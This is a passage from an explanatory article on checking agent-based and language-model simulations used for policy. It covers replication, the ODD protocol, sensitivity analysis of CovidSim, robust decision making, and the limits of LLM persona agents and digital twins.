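1. The student had misunderstood some variable names and counted helpful agents instead of acts of help. Correcting this did not bring the models closer.
2. In the original, agents interacted before they reproduced. In the new version they reproduced first, so newcomers had no chance to improve their odds of having offspring, and the population was smaller.
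3. The original shuffled the list of agents before they reproduced. The new version always used the same order, so the same agents kept getting the first claim on empty space.

After these corrections, the share of ethnocentric agents was 75%, close enough to the original. The share of interactions in which agents cooperated was still statistically different, at 76.8% against the original's 74.2%. Wilensky and Rand set this difference aside because the original paper's main claim was about ethnocentrism. That is reasonable, but they matched only two of the three measures they had chosen, with just ten runs of each model.

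When a rebuilt model disagrees with the original, either program could be at fault. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, dealt with this by rebuilding a published model twice, independently. Because their two versions matched, they could criticise the original with confidence, and they found weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. They concluded that nobody should trust a simulation that others have not replicated. Radax and Rengs rebuilt Epstein's 1998 model of cooperation. Their results looked much like the original's but passed only some of the statistical tests, which they took as a hint that Epstein's description left some assumptions unstated.

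### Describing a model so that others can rebuild it

The usual standard for describing agent-based models is *ODD*, short for Overview, Design concepts, Details, which ecologists first published in 2006. It has seven parts:

1. the model's purpose, and the patterns for judging it
2. its agents and other entities, with their variables and scales
3. what happens at each step, and in what order
4. the ideas behind the design, such as how agents learn and where chance comes in
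5. the starting conditions
6. any outside data that drive the model
7. the detailed rules for each process

In the third part of a description of the small epidemic model, the modeller would state that people recover at the end of the day, after meeting others. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) updated the standard in *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* and recommended pointing readers to the relevant sections of the code.

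Grimm, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models*, report a 2009 experiment in which researchers rewrote the descriptions of 18 models in the ODD format and then rebuilt the models. The researchers had not helped build any of the originals and began without the original code. They reproduced at least one main result for 15 models, partly succeeded with two and failed with one. The work took an average of five days per model. Eight of the original descriptions lacked key information, such as parameter values or rules. Most of the models were fairly simple, so a large policy model would probably be much harder to rebuild.

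Two readers can interpret even a complete ODD description differently because it is written in ordinary prose. *VISA* (He, 2026) proposes replacing the description with eight linked tables that a computer can check for consistency. The paper uses them to rebuild two models in another programming language, but reports that a third could not be rebuilt because it relied on a proprietary software library and unavailable data.

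ODD also has no place for the instructions given to language-model agents, or for the way a program turns their replies into actions. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, show why this matters by rebuilding a published simulation in which 24 agents try to settle on one of two letters. The original instructs the language model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. With that instruction, 35% of the rebuilt runs settled on the letter that individual agents tended to favour. When the model answered as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on that letter. The original paper states the instruction, but a reader could easily miss it. Downes and colleagues used a different language model from the original, so their result does not show that the original simulation is equally sensitive. They also reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents and found that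 none fully specified its main request to the language model.

### Models rebuilt by AI

Language models can now do some of the rebuilding. In *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models the ODD description of a predator-prey model and asked each six times to write a program from it. If a program worked, they ran it 30 times under each of two sets of parameters and compared the results with the original's. All six of GPT-4.1's programs passed, as did four of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. None of the open models they ran on their own computer produced one that passed.

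Three programs from other models matched the original under the first set of parameters but clearly failed to match it under the second, which produces denser populations. Agreement under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence of agreement under others, and an AI searching for the best intervention may try conditions under which nobody has compared the programs. Fachada and colleagues also used tests that assume equivalence unless the data show a difference, so a program with a small error could have passed.

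The predator-prey model was an easy case in some ways, since its description is unusually complete and has been public since 2015. But the language models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested how well systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could rebuild statistical analyses from published papers. The best system's estimates fell within the original 95% intervals more than 80% of the time.

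*A Dual-LLM Supervised Workflow for Replicating Agent-based Models* (Crooks, 2026) describes using GPT-5.4 to translate an existing simulation into another programming language. One copy planned and reviewed the work, another wrote the code, and a researcher approved each stage. The original and the translation showed the same broad patterns across 729 combinations of settings, which is relational equivalence. However, GPT-5.4 worked from the original code, so it could easily have copied any mistakes in it. Wilensky and Rand warn human modellers about the same risk and advise them to attempt a version from the description before studying the code. If one language model builds two versions from a description, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the language model may fill a gap in the description the same way both times.

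### When two models agree and are both wrong

If two people build a model independently and their results match closely, a coding error is unlikely to explain the results, since both people would have had to make the same mistake or two mistakes with the same effect. The results also don't depend on a choice that one programmer made without mentioning it. But both models can still be wrong if they share a false assumption.

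In the town from the earlier example, half the people meet 2 others a day and half meet 18. Two teams model it with separate programs in different languages, but both assume that everyone meets 10, and they fit their models to the same early cases. The two models would pass any reasonable equivalence test. But like the fitted model in that example, both predict far too many infections and greatly underestimate the effect of a cap of eight contacts a day.

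Suppose a third team lets the number of contacts vary and gets the right answer. An official who treated the models as votes would side with the first two teams and reject the cap. Docking would be more useful. When the third team sets everyone's contacts to 10 and refits its model, it gets the same results as the others, so the disagreement must come entirely from how contacts vary between people. The town can then settle it by surveying people about their contacts.

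Modelling teams often share assumptions because they have read the same research, used the same data or borrowed each other's code. Comparing their models, or trying out a learned decision rule in a second simulator, can therefore catch only errors that the two models do not share. Axtell and colleagues wanted docking to become routine but accepted that it would not replace testing models against the real world.

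## Sensitivity: does the conclusion survive other reasonable choices?

Anyone who builds a simulation makes choices that could reasonably have been different, such as the infection probability or the order in which agents act. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how much the output changes when those choices change.

Sensitivity analysis is not validation, because a result can hold under every variation and still be false. In the wine tax example, a modeller could vary the numbers of households and bottles, and every version would predict that tripling the tax triples the revenue. They would all be wrong, because none lets people shop in the next town.

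A result that changes under other reasonable choices may well be true, but nobody can use it yet. The cap of eight contacts a day makes the epidemic shrink if people normally have 15 contacts, but not if they have 10. Neil Ferguson, who led the COVID-19 modelling at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that sensitivity analysis presents uncertainty but does not reduce it. It can, however, show which data are worth collecting.

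### Varying one parameter, or all of them

The simplest method is to vary one parameter at a time while holding the others at their starting values. Suppose the town plans to test people and ask anyone infected to stay at home. Without the programme each case causes 1.5 others, and anyone who tests positive and stays at home infects nobody. The modeller does not know what share of infected people the tests will find, or what share of those will stay at home. Either could be as low as 10% or as high as 90%. New cases per case are then

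1.5 × (1 − share found × share of those who stay at home)

| | 10% stay at home | 90% stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find 10% | 1.485 | 1.365 |
| Tests find 90% | 1.365 | 0.285 |

The epidemic collapses if the share found and the share who stay at home are both high, but a modeller who varies one at a time never tests that combination. If the modeller starts from the pessimistic corner of the table, where both are low, raising the share found to 90% gives 1.365, and so does resetting it and raising the share who stay at home instead. These results make it look as if neither parameter matters much and the programme can't stop the epidemic.

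A *global* analysis varies all the parameters together. One common version divides the variance of the output among them, using *Sobol indices*. The first-order index of a parameter *X* for an output *Y* is

S = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

To calculate it, the modeller fixes *X* at one value, averages the output over everything else, and repeats this for the other values of *X*. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. If the four combinations above are equally likely, the average is 1.425 when tests find 10% and 0.825 when they find 90%. Those two averages have a variance of 0.09, and the four outputs have a variance of about 0.238, so the index is about 0.38. The index for staying at home is the same. Together the two inputs explain 76% of the variance, and their interaction explains the other 24%.

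The indices depend on the ranges the modeller chose. If a survey established that 90% of people would stay at home, all the remaining variance would come from testing. The indices also measure effects on the output, which can differ from effects on the decision. A parameter that doubles infections under every plan will have a large index but may not change which plan is best.

### CovidSim and the decisions of March 2020

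CovidSim is an agent-based model that simulates people in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Ferguson's group adapted it from a pandemic influenza model. On 16 March 2020 they published its results in Report 9, which projected up to half a million deaths in the UK if the country did nothing to slow the virus. The government introduced advisory restrictions that day and a mandatory lockdown a week later, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The University of Cambridge notes that people have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* calls Report 9 one of several pieces of modelling that informed the government.

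Imperial did not publish the code immediately, and the model drew heavy criticism. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher who co-founded the code-checking service Codecheck, then independently reran the analysis on a reworked version of the program. Most of the numbers were within 5% of those in Report 9, and the trends were the same. But Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and a rerun with the same parameters can't show how much the results depend on those parameters.

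In 2021 researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published a study of that second question. They counted 940 parameters in CovidSim, although many were not used in the COVID-19 runs, including most of those for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial team, they tested 60 and kept the 19 that affected the output most. Testing every combination of just two values for each of the 19 would have taken 524,288 runs. They used 3,000 runs per scenario instead, most of them to vary the parameters to which the output responded most.

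Both scenarios combined social distancing, home isolation, household quarantine, and school and university closures. Distancing and closures switched on and off depending on the number of new intensive-care cases each week.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Initial new cases per case | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that switch restrictions on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
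| Average spread of the inputs (standard deviation / mean) | 20% | 20% |
| Average spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Variance due to the three most important parameters | about 50% | about 67% |

The three parameters were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before infected people isolate, and how much social distancing reduces contacts. The last two describe how an intervention would work in practice, and in March 2020 there was very little evidence about either.

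Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few combinations of parameters gave five or six times as many. In the looser scenario, a single run with Report 9's values reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other reasonable values got there in under 200, so an official who saw only the single run would not have known that deaths could rise that fast.

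Even these wide ranges did not match the deaths that followed. The simulated epidemics started too slowly, and by the end of June 2020 the UK had already recorded about 40,000 deaths. The study had held the initial number of new cases per case fixed within each scenario, so varying the other parameters could not show how much the forecasts depended on it. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, by a team in Edinburgh, found that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well if Imperial had assumed a higher initial value.

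The broad advice held up much better than the numbers. The projected half a million deaths hardly depend on CovidSim's details. If four-fifths of 67 million people catch a disease that kills 0.9% of them, about 480,000 die, and halving the fatality rate would still leave 240,000 deaths. The projection does assume that people would carry on as normal while hospitals filled up, which they almost certainly would not have. Varying the 19 parameters could not reveal this error, because the assumption is part of the model's structure.

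Report 9's argument for suppression, which means getting each infected person to infect fewer than one other on average, also looks fairly secure. According to Imperial, the Edinburgh team found that without a vaccine none of the milder strategies would have brought predicted deaths below 200,000. Six times the 8,700 deaths predicted for the stricter suppression scenario is only about 52,000. The margin is narrower for the looser scenario, where the single run gave 50,000 deaths. A better test would run both kinds of strategy with each set of parameters and count how often the ranking reverses, but the 2021 study varied parameters only for suppression.

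Claims that needed a particular number did not survive. These included how many people would die under a given trigger and whether hospitals would have enough intensive-care beds. The same caution applies to later estimates. Civil Service World reports that the Covid Inquiry, relying on modelling, estimated that locking down on 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. An earlier lockdown would have saved lives in almost any model of a fast-growing epidemic, but the figure of 23,000 depends on how fast infections were growing that week and how far people had already cut their contacts.

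### When the wording of a prompt is a parameter

A modeller who uses language-model agents makes many choices that do not look like parameters. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests some of them in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both do and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.

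Ye and colleagues told each player that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, wording this as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table with the same meaning. They ran each version 30 times. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. The format changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the players saw the history of the game usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points.

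In a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. A researcher who tried only one format would conclude either that these simulated people nearly always cooperate or that they seldom do, depending on the format, and running more seeds would only make the researcher more confident. DeepSeek was less steady than it had first seemed, with a gap of 7.7 points between its two most different formats.

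The follow-up also found that switching from paragraph to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. Each copy was probably reacting to the other's refusals to cooperate. The effect was also larger when Claude and Gemini played copies of themselves, but smaller for DeepSeek. Testing a prompt on one agent at a time is therefore a poor guide to how a simulated society will behave.

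Their other experiment was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate AI. Over 15 rounds, agents saw their neighbours' posts and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues measured the share of interactions between agents on the same side, and treated anything over half as an echo chamber. In the first study, using GPT-5.2:

- Starting from the network in which like-minded agents were least clustered, the share was 46%. With slightly more clustering it was 54%, so a small change decided whether there was an echo chamber at all.
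- Giving the best-connected positions to agents with different opinions moved the share between 69% and 76%. The echo chamber was always there, but its strength varied.
- Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share from 54% to 57%.
- Changing how often agents became active, or how many rounds they remembered, made no significant difference.

The last two findings did not hold up when the same team asked nearly the same question a few months later. In that follow-up, again with GPT-5.2, how often agents became active had a clear effect, but the number of posts did not. A null result in one audit is therefore weak evidence that a choice is harmless.

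Ye and colleagues distinguish between two reasons a result might change. Real social networks differ in how clustered they are, so sensitivity to clustering shows where a conclusion applies. Bulleted-list formatting has no counterpart in a real society, so a conclusion that changes with the format depends on the implementation. The distinction is useful, but some choices fall in between. Limiting agents' memory, for example, could reflect how people really are or just save money on computing.

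One proposed audit tests a claim by varying the simulation at three levels. At the agent level, researchers vary the language model, persona and memory. At the interaction level, they vary who acts when, what actions are available and how an intervention reaches people. At the system level, they vary the network, institutions and population size. They also vary the presentation, such as the format, wording and order of instructions. Before looking at any results, they write down the claim, the changes they will try and what would count as the claim surviving.

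Stronger claims need more sensitivity checks. A study that only suggests a hypothesis should at least show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or language model. A claim about why something happens needs checks on the agents, their interactions and the environment. Policy advice needs the most checks, because readers may take a simulated effect for a prediction. Ye and colleagues regard even a claim that passes as weaker than evidence from human subjects, because these checks don't test whether language-model agents resemble people.

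The scheme has 13 kinds of choice, so a full audit with just two options for each would take 8,192 runs, before any repeats. Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim, which is sensible but could miss unexpected interactions. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) took the global approach, running 595 simulations of a social network with seven choices set at random. The choice of language model mattered most, but it explained only about 9% of the variance in how far agents moved towards consensus. Some effects appeared only with certain models or population sizes, so Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably predict how a simulation will behave by testing each choice separately.

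### Choosing what works in many versions

Some disagreements between versions of a model will remain however much analysis the modeller does. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed *robust decision making* as a way to choose a plan despite these disagreements. It means looking for a plan that does acceptably well across many plausible versions of a model, instead of the plan that does best in one. Analysts run each candidate plan in hundreds or thousands of versions, find the conditions in which it fails, and then try to change the plan to cope with them.

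The two teams' models of the small epidemic provide an example. Suppose an official considers a cap of eight contacts a day as bad as 1,500 infections, and a cap of five as bad as 2,500. The table adds these numbers to the infections in a town of 10,000, ignoring the few that occur when an outbreak shrinks from the start. A plan's *regret* is its total minus the best plan's total in the same version.

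| | Cost if people normally have 10 contacts | Cost if people normally have 15 contacts | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5,800 | 5,800 | 4,300 |
| Cap of eight | 4,600 | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| Cap of five | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |

An optimiser given only the 15-contact model would choose the cap of eight, which would be a very bad choice if the other model were right. The cap of five is never far from the best choice. The analyst then looks for conditions under which this cap would fail. Among the model versions that fit the case counts, the epidemic keeps growing under a cap of five only if people normally have fewer than 7.5 contacts a day, which a survey could check.

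Critics object that this way of choosing favours timid plans, since someone can always imagine a version in which a bold plan goes wrong. In this example it favours the strictest plan, because doing nothing is also a choice and has the largest regret. But the critics are partly right, because adding one far-fetched version can change the advice. Suppose someone adds a third version, in which the virus dies out by itself. In that version the cap of five has a regret of 2,500 and the cap of eight has a regret of 1,500. With all three versions included, the cap of eight has the smallest worst regret.

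The analyst should therefore check each version against the data. If cases in the town are already rising steadily, the analyst should drop the third version because it does not fit. When the data can't exclude a version, the official may have to judge how likely it is. With only the two original versions, the cap of five has the lower average cost as long as the chance that people normally have 10 contacts is above about 32%, so an official who was very confident in the 15-contact model could reasonably choose the cap of eight.

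A plan can also change as evidence comes in. The town could start with the cap of five, survey 400 people in the first week, and relax the cap to eight if the respondents normally meet about 15 others a day.

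## When language models play the people

In a conventional agent-based model, the modeller has to write rules for how people behave. In the epidemic example, the modeller had to guess whether people who lose their contacts at school and work would replace them by seeing friends. A *language-model agent* is a simulated person whose choices and speech come from a large language model. Using one removes the need to write that rule, but someone then has to check whether the language model behaves like the people it simulates.

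### How a language-model agent works

Each agent has a *persona*, a description of the person it represents. According to Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, modellers write personas by hand, generate them with AI or take them from data. Agents often also have a *memory*, a store of text about what has happened to them. In an epidemic simulation, one agent's day might go like this:

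1. The program puts together a prompt. It contains the persona (a bus driver of 41 with two children and €400 in savings), a few relevant memories (a colleague fell ill on Tuesday) and the situation (schools close tomorrow, with the text of the official notice).
2. The prompt also lists the available actions, such as going to work, staying at home or visiting a friend. The language model replies with a choice, often with a reason.
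3. The program turns the reply into a change in the simulated world. If the driver visits a friend, either one can infect the other.
4. The program adds the day's events to the memories of everyone involved and moves on to the next agent.

Here the persona exists only in the prompt. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) contrasts this with training the language model further, for example on personal descriptions or samples of the behaviour it should imitate.

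The main attraction of these agents is that they can read a policy and respond in ways nobody programmed. In the wine tax example, the modeller's rule didn't allow for shopping in the next town, but a language-model agent that read about a €3 tax could easily respond that way. This would partly answer the Lucas critique. However, the city's revenue depends on how many people make the trip, so an accurate revenue forecast would also require the agents to make it about as often as real shoppers do.

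### The best results so far

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each and used the transcripts as personas for language-model agents. These agents answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The agents matched their human counterparts' answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

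Other researchers have asked language models to predict the results of experiments. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments with about 105,000 participants. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. However, language models tend to overestimate the size of effects, as Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) note in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. Such predictions are therefore more useful for choosing between two messages than for deciding whether either would have a large enough effect to be worth sending.

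Several companies, including Aaru and Simile, which Park co-founded, now sell simulated people to businesses and political campaigns. Academics from New York University and the London School of Economics led a test of another company, Electric Twin. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Electric Twin's simulated answers closely matched those of 7,755 people in the UK, recruited through seven online services. An online summary of published research, *synthetic respondents*, lists a study in which simulated consumers ranked personal care products with 90% of the reliability real consumers show when they answer twice. However, the simulated consumers' answers were too similar to one another to measure how much people liked any one product.

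These are good results for a young technology, but they mostly concern survey answers, and an official who wants to close schools needs to know how people will behave.

### Copies of real people

A *digital twin* is an agent that represents one specific person. Peng and colleagues built twins of a representative panel of Americans, basing each twin on that person's answers to 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. They then ran 19 new studies on the people and the twins, using GPT-4.1 to simulate the twins. They had registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a certain article.

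The twins' accuracy was about 75%, which means that the average answer was off by a quarter of the scale, or one point on a scale from 1 to 5, not that three-quarters of the answers were right. Random answers would have scored 63%. When the same people answered a different set of questions twice, their second answers scored 82% against their first by this measure. If Peng and colleagues had divided by this 82%, as Park and colleagues divided by people's own consistency, the twins would have scored 92% and random answers 77%. The interview study scored answers differently, so its 85% is not directly comparable, but any figure of this kind should be reported with a baseline.

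A useful baseline is an agent given only 14 basic facts about a person, such as age, sex, income and party. These agents were about as accurate as the full twins, so most of the 500 answers added little to accuracy. The extra detail did help the twins capture differences between people, but for a typical outcome the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.2, which means that the twins accounted for only about 4% of those differences. A standard machine-learning method would still have needed answers from about 180 participants in each new study to do as well.

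The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only about 10 people. Adding more twins would not reduce this error much, as polling more people would, because all the twins share the language model's biases. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the survey company Verasight similarly found that using ten times as many agents barely improved the estimates.

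In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a test of digital twins. Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly and make especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The same month, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they represent.

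### Stereotypes and lost variety

Language-model agents can exaggerate the differences between groups while making the people within each group too similar. Smith and colleagues found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the Pew Research Center's synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. Pew had noted in May that earlier studies found AI estimates stereotyped people and understated disagreement.

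A simulation can make both errors and still get the total right. Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods of equal size, and a new vaccination centre has the support of 60% of people in the first and 40% in the second. A simulation puts these figures at 95% and 5%. Support across the whole town is 50% in both cases, but 40% of the actual opponents live in the first neighbourhood, compared with 5% in the simulation. An official who used the simulation to decide where to send leaflets meant for opponents would send nearly all of them to the second neighbourhood and miss a large share of the intended readers.

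Tests have found errors of this kind. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, describe an earlier Verasight test in which overall figures were within 4 percentage points of the human results, but subgroup errors averaged 10 points and reached 30. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *Structural Consistency of Silicon Samples Generated by Large Language Models*, asked older models about abortion and immigration. The models gave minority opinions too rarely, and their accuracy at one level of grouping did not carry over to others.

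Newer evidence suggests that the errors are also hard to predict. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading language models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. That baseline has an advantage, since nobody can calculate the average without doing the survey, but the models' ideas about group differences still added more error than they removed. Depending on the topic, the models made groups too similar or too different, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They were less accurate for people with little education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Policies are often meant to help these groups, so a simulation can be least reliable for the people officials most need it to represent.

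Simulated answers can also have the wrong relationships to each other. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article in a magazine for political campaigners, describes a comparison of AI-generated answers with those in a large American election survey. In the AI-generated data, 48% of the estimated relationships differed significantly from the human ones, and nearly a third of those (about 15% of the total) pointed in the opposite direction. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models may do better. Errors like these could lead a government to offer help to people who need it less.

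### How a correct average can reverse a decision

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This lower variation matters most when a policy depends on persuading a certain share of people.

In the small epidemic model, each case causes 1.5 others. Suppose a town offers infected people money to stay at home, and those who accept infect nobody. The outbreak will shrink if more than a third accept. Each person has a minimum payment they would accept, and the town can afford to offer €240.

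| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable payment, spread evenly over the range | €100 to €500 | €200 to €400 |
| Average lowest acceptable payment | €300 | €300 |
| Share who accept €240 | 35% | 20% |
| New cases per case | 0.975 | 1.2 |

The simulated average is exactly right, but the simulation leaves out the people at both ends of the range. As a result, too few simulated people would accept a low payment, and the simulation would lead the town to reject a payment that would have shrunk the outbreak.

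With a more infectious disease, the same error would make a bad plan look good. If each case causes 2.5 others, the epidemic keeps growing unless more than 60% of infected people accept. A payment of €330 would persuade 65% of the simulated people but only 57.5% of the real ones, so the town would pay for a scheme that failed.

A modeller can widen the spread of the simulated answers to match that in a survey of real people. This would correct the error in the example above, but the town would first have to survey real people about payments, and would then have little need for the simulated answers.

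### From realistic people to realistic crowds

*Individual validity* means that each agent responds as the person it represents would. *Collective validity* means that when the agents interact, the group behaves as a real group would. Individual validity does not guarantee collective validity, even when the individual errors are tiny.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated the problem with the example of a riot. In a similar example about panic buying, 100 shoppers hear a rumour of a shortage. One will hoard whatever the others do. Another will hoard if at least one other person does, a third if at least two others do, and so on, up to a shopper who will hoard only if all 99 others do. The first shopper sets off the second, those two set off the third, and eventually all 100 hoard.

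Suppose a simulation gets 99 of the shoppers right, but the one who should wait for one other person to hoard waits for two. The first shopper hoards, nobody follows, and the simulation predicts one hoarder instead of 100. Testing the agents one at a time would still show 99% accuracy, and their average threshold would be almost exactly right.

Lost variety makes this worse, because unusual people often set off wider changes in behaviour. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab says in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that language models imitate average behaviour well but reproduce outliers poorly, and outliers can shift other people's political opinions. If the simulation left out the first shopper, nobody would hoard. Interaction can also magnify the language model's quirks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments described earlier, the layout of the instructions mattered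 much more when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself than when it played against fixed rules.

Li and Tao add that much of social life happens outside conversation. People respond to prices, laws, queues and the posts a website shows them. Suppose a government wants to know what would happen if social networks showed fewer false stories. A simulation in which agents only exchange messages has no ranking system to change, so the modeller might just tell the agents that false stories are now less common. The result would then depend on how the language model interpreted that statement. To test the policy, the modeller would have to simulate how the network selects posts, and check that part against data as well.

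### How researchers have checked these simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact to simulate human social behaviour. They found them by searching a publication database in March 2025 and following up references. The studies used five kinds of validation:

- *Human or human-like judgement*: researchers, experts, crowd-workers or another language model rate how plausible the behaviour is.
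- *Well-known social patterns*: researchers see whether the outcome resembles something familiar, without measuring how closely.
- *Similar models*: researchers compare the results with those of an earlier simulation.
- *Human data*: researchers compare the output with real behaviour, such as social media posts or experimental results.
- *Internal consistency*: researchers vary the settings or repeat the runs.

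Only comparison with human data directly tests whether the agents behave like people, and how good a test it is depends on which data the researchers choose. In one study the reviewers describe, people tried to tell simulated Reddit conversations from real ones. A language model whose posts pass for real might still be wrong about what would happen if Reddit changed its rules. Another study simulated an epidemic resembling COVID-19 and assessed whether agents made sensible decisions, such as staying at home when ill. Real people do not always make sensible decisions, and an epidemic model has to be roughly right about how many people make bad ones.

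Larooij and Törnberg ask, at a minimum, that the test match the simulation's purpose, that the evidence come from people, and that the results hold over several runs. They conclude that studies often rely on plausibility, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism, and that language models may make agent-based models harder to validate. Simulations that use language models lack both the simplicity that lets readers understand a small formal model and the evidence behind a model built closely on data.

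One person classified all the studies, and the field has grown quickly since the search. But Li and Tao describe much the same habits in 2026. Many papers present a few convincing transcripts or runs, report little about how much results vary between runs, and make few comparisons with simpler methods.

### When the model has read the answer

Language models are trained on text that includes scientific papers, news reports and opinion polls. If a simulated population reproduces a famous experiment, the model may be repeating the published result. This is leakage, as in the earlier tests on unseen data, but it is harder to rule out because few outsiders know exactly what text a model was trained on. Larooij and Törnberg warn that behaviour that seems to emerge from the agents' interactions may instead come from studies of the same phenomenon in the training text.

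Todd and Wolpin kept the results of PROGRESA, the Mexican school subsidy, out of their model, but a language model's training data almost certainly includes text about them. If agents playing Mexican parents responded to the subsidy as the real parents did, that would be very weak evidence that they could predict responses to an untested policy.

Some results look like leakage. Verasight's strongest system was off by about 2 points on questions that pollsters ask often, but by up to 12.8 points on newer ones. The newer questions may also have been harder in other ways. But when Hewitt and colleagues looked only at experiments whose results were still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, the correlation was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole set, so memorization can't explain most of that success.

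The simplest safeguard is to register a forecast in advance and record the exact version of the language model. Researchers can also run new experiments, as Peng and colleagues did in some of their 19 studies, or change a well-known experiment so that the published answer would be wrong. For example, they could alter the payoffs in an economic game so that cooperation is no longer profitable. If the agents still cooperate as often as people did in the original, they are probably repeating material from the language model's training data. In all these tests, the agents must not be able to look up the answer online.

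The US Senate elections of November 2026 tested language models on events they could not have read about. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls of 14 races with polling averages from the same day. The typical error in the gap between the two main parties was 8.3 percentage points for the synthetic polls and 6.4 for the averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races are too few to establish that synthetic polls are less accurate. But the design was sound, and companies that sell simulated people could use it at every election.

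To test its agents for policy use, a company or research group could register their predictions of an intervention's effect before a randomised trial reported its results, as Cori and colleagues did with their HIV model. It would learn more from a few such trials than from another hundred survey questions.

### What the agents are good for

Novelli and colleagues wrote rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. According to Karpas, the rules allow parties to use these groups for low-risk work such as internal brainstorming, but not for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to join an alliance. The rules also advise against using simulated groups to find out how voters make sense of politics.

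The evidence supports a similar division for governments. Language-model agents are useful for generating responses that a modeller has missed, such as shopping in the next town. The modeller can then look for data on how common each response is. Governments can also use the agents to test a questionnaire before real people see it, or to narrow 50 versions of a public notice to the five most promising for a proper experiment. A mistake in any of these uses does little harm, because people still provide the evidence for the final decision.

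The agents cannot yet provide that evidence when a decision depends on the size of an effect, how a particular group will respond, whether enough people will comply, or how behaviour will spread through a crowd. In the payment example, the town could instead ask 100 randomly chosen residents how much they would need to be paid to stay at home. The sampling error in the average would typically be only 0.1 standard deviations, less than a third of the digital twins' typical error, and the answers would also show how much people differ. Some residents would no doubt misjudge what they would do, so the town should also track how many people accept the first payments.

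## Why optimisation finds the simulator's errors

Most of the tests described so far measure a simulator's errors on ordinary data or on a few interventions that people chose. An AI system that searches for the best decision rule tends to select rules that the simulator overrates, because overrating raises a rule's score. A simulator can therefore be good enough for comparing four proposals but not for searching through millions.

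### The winner looks better than it is

A rule's score in the simulator has two parts:

simulated value = true value + error

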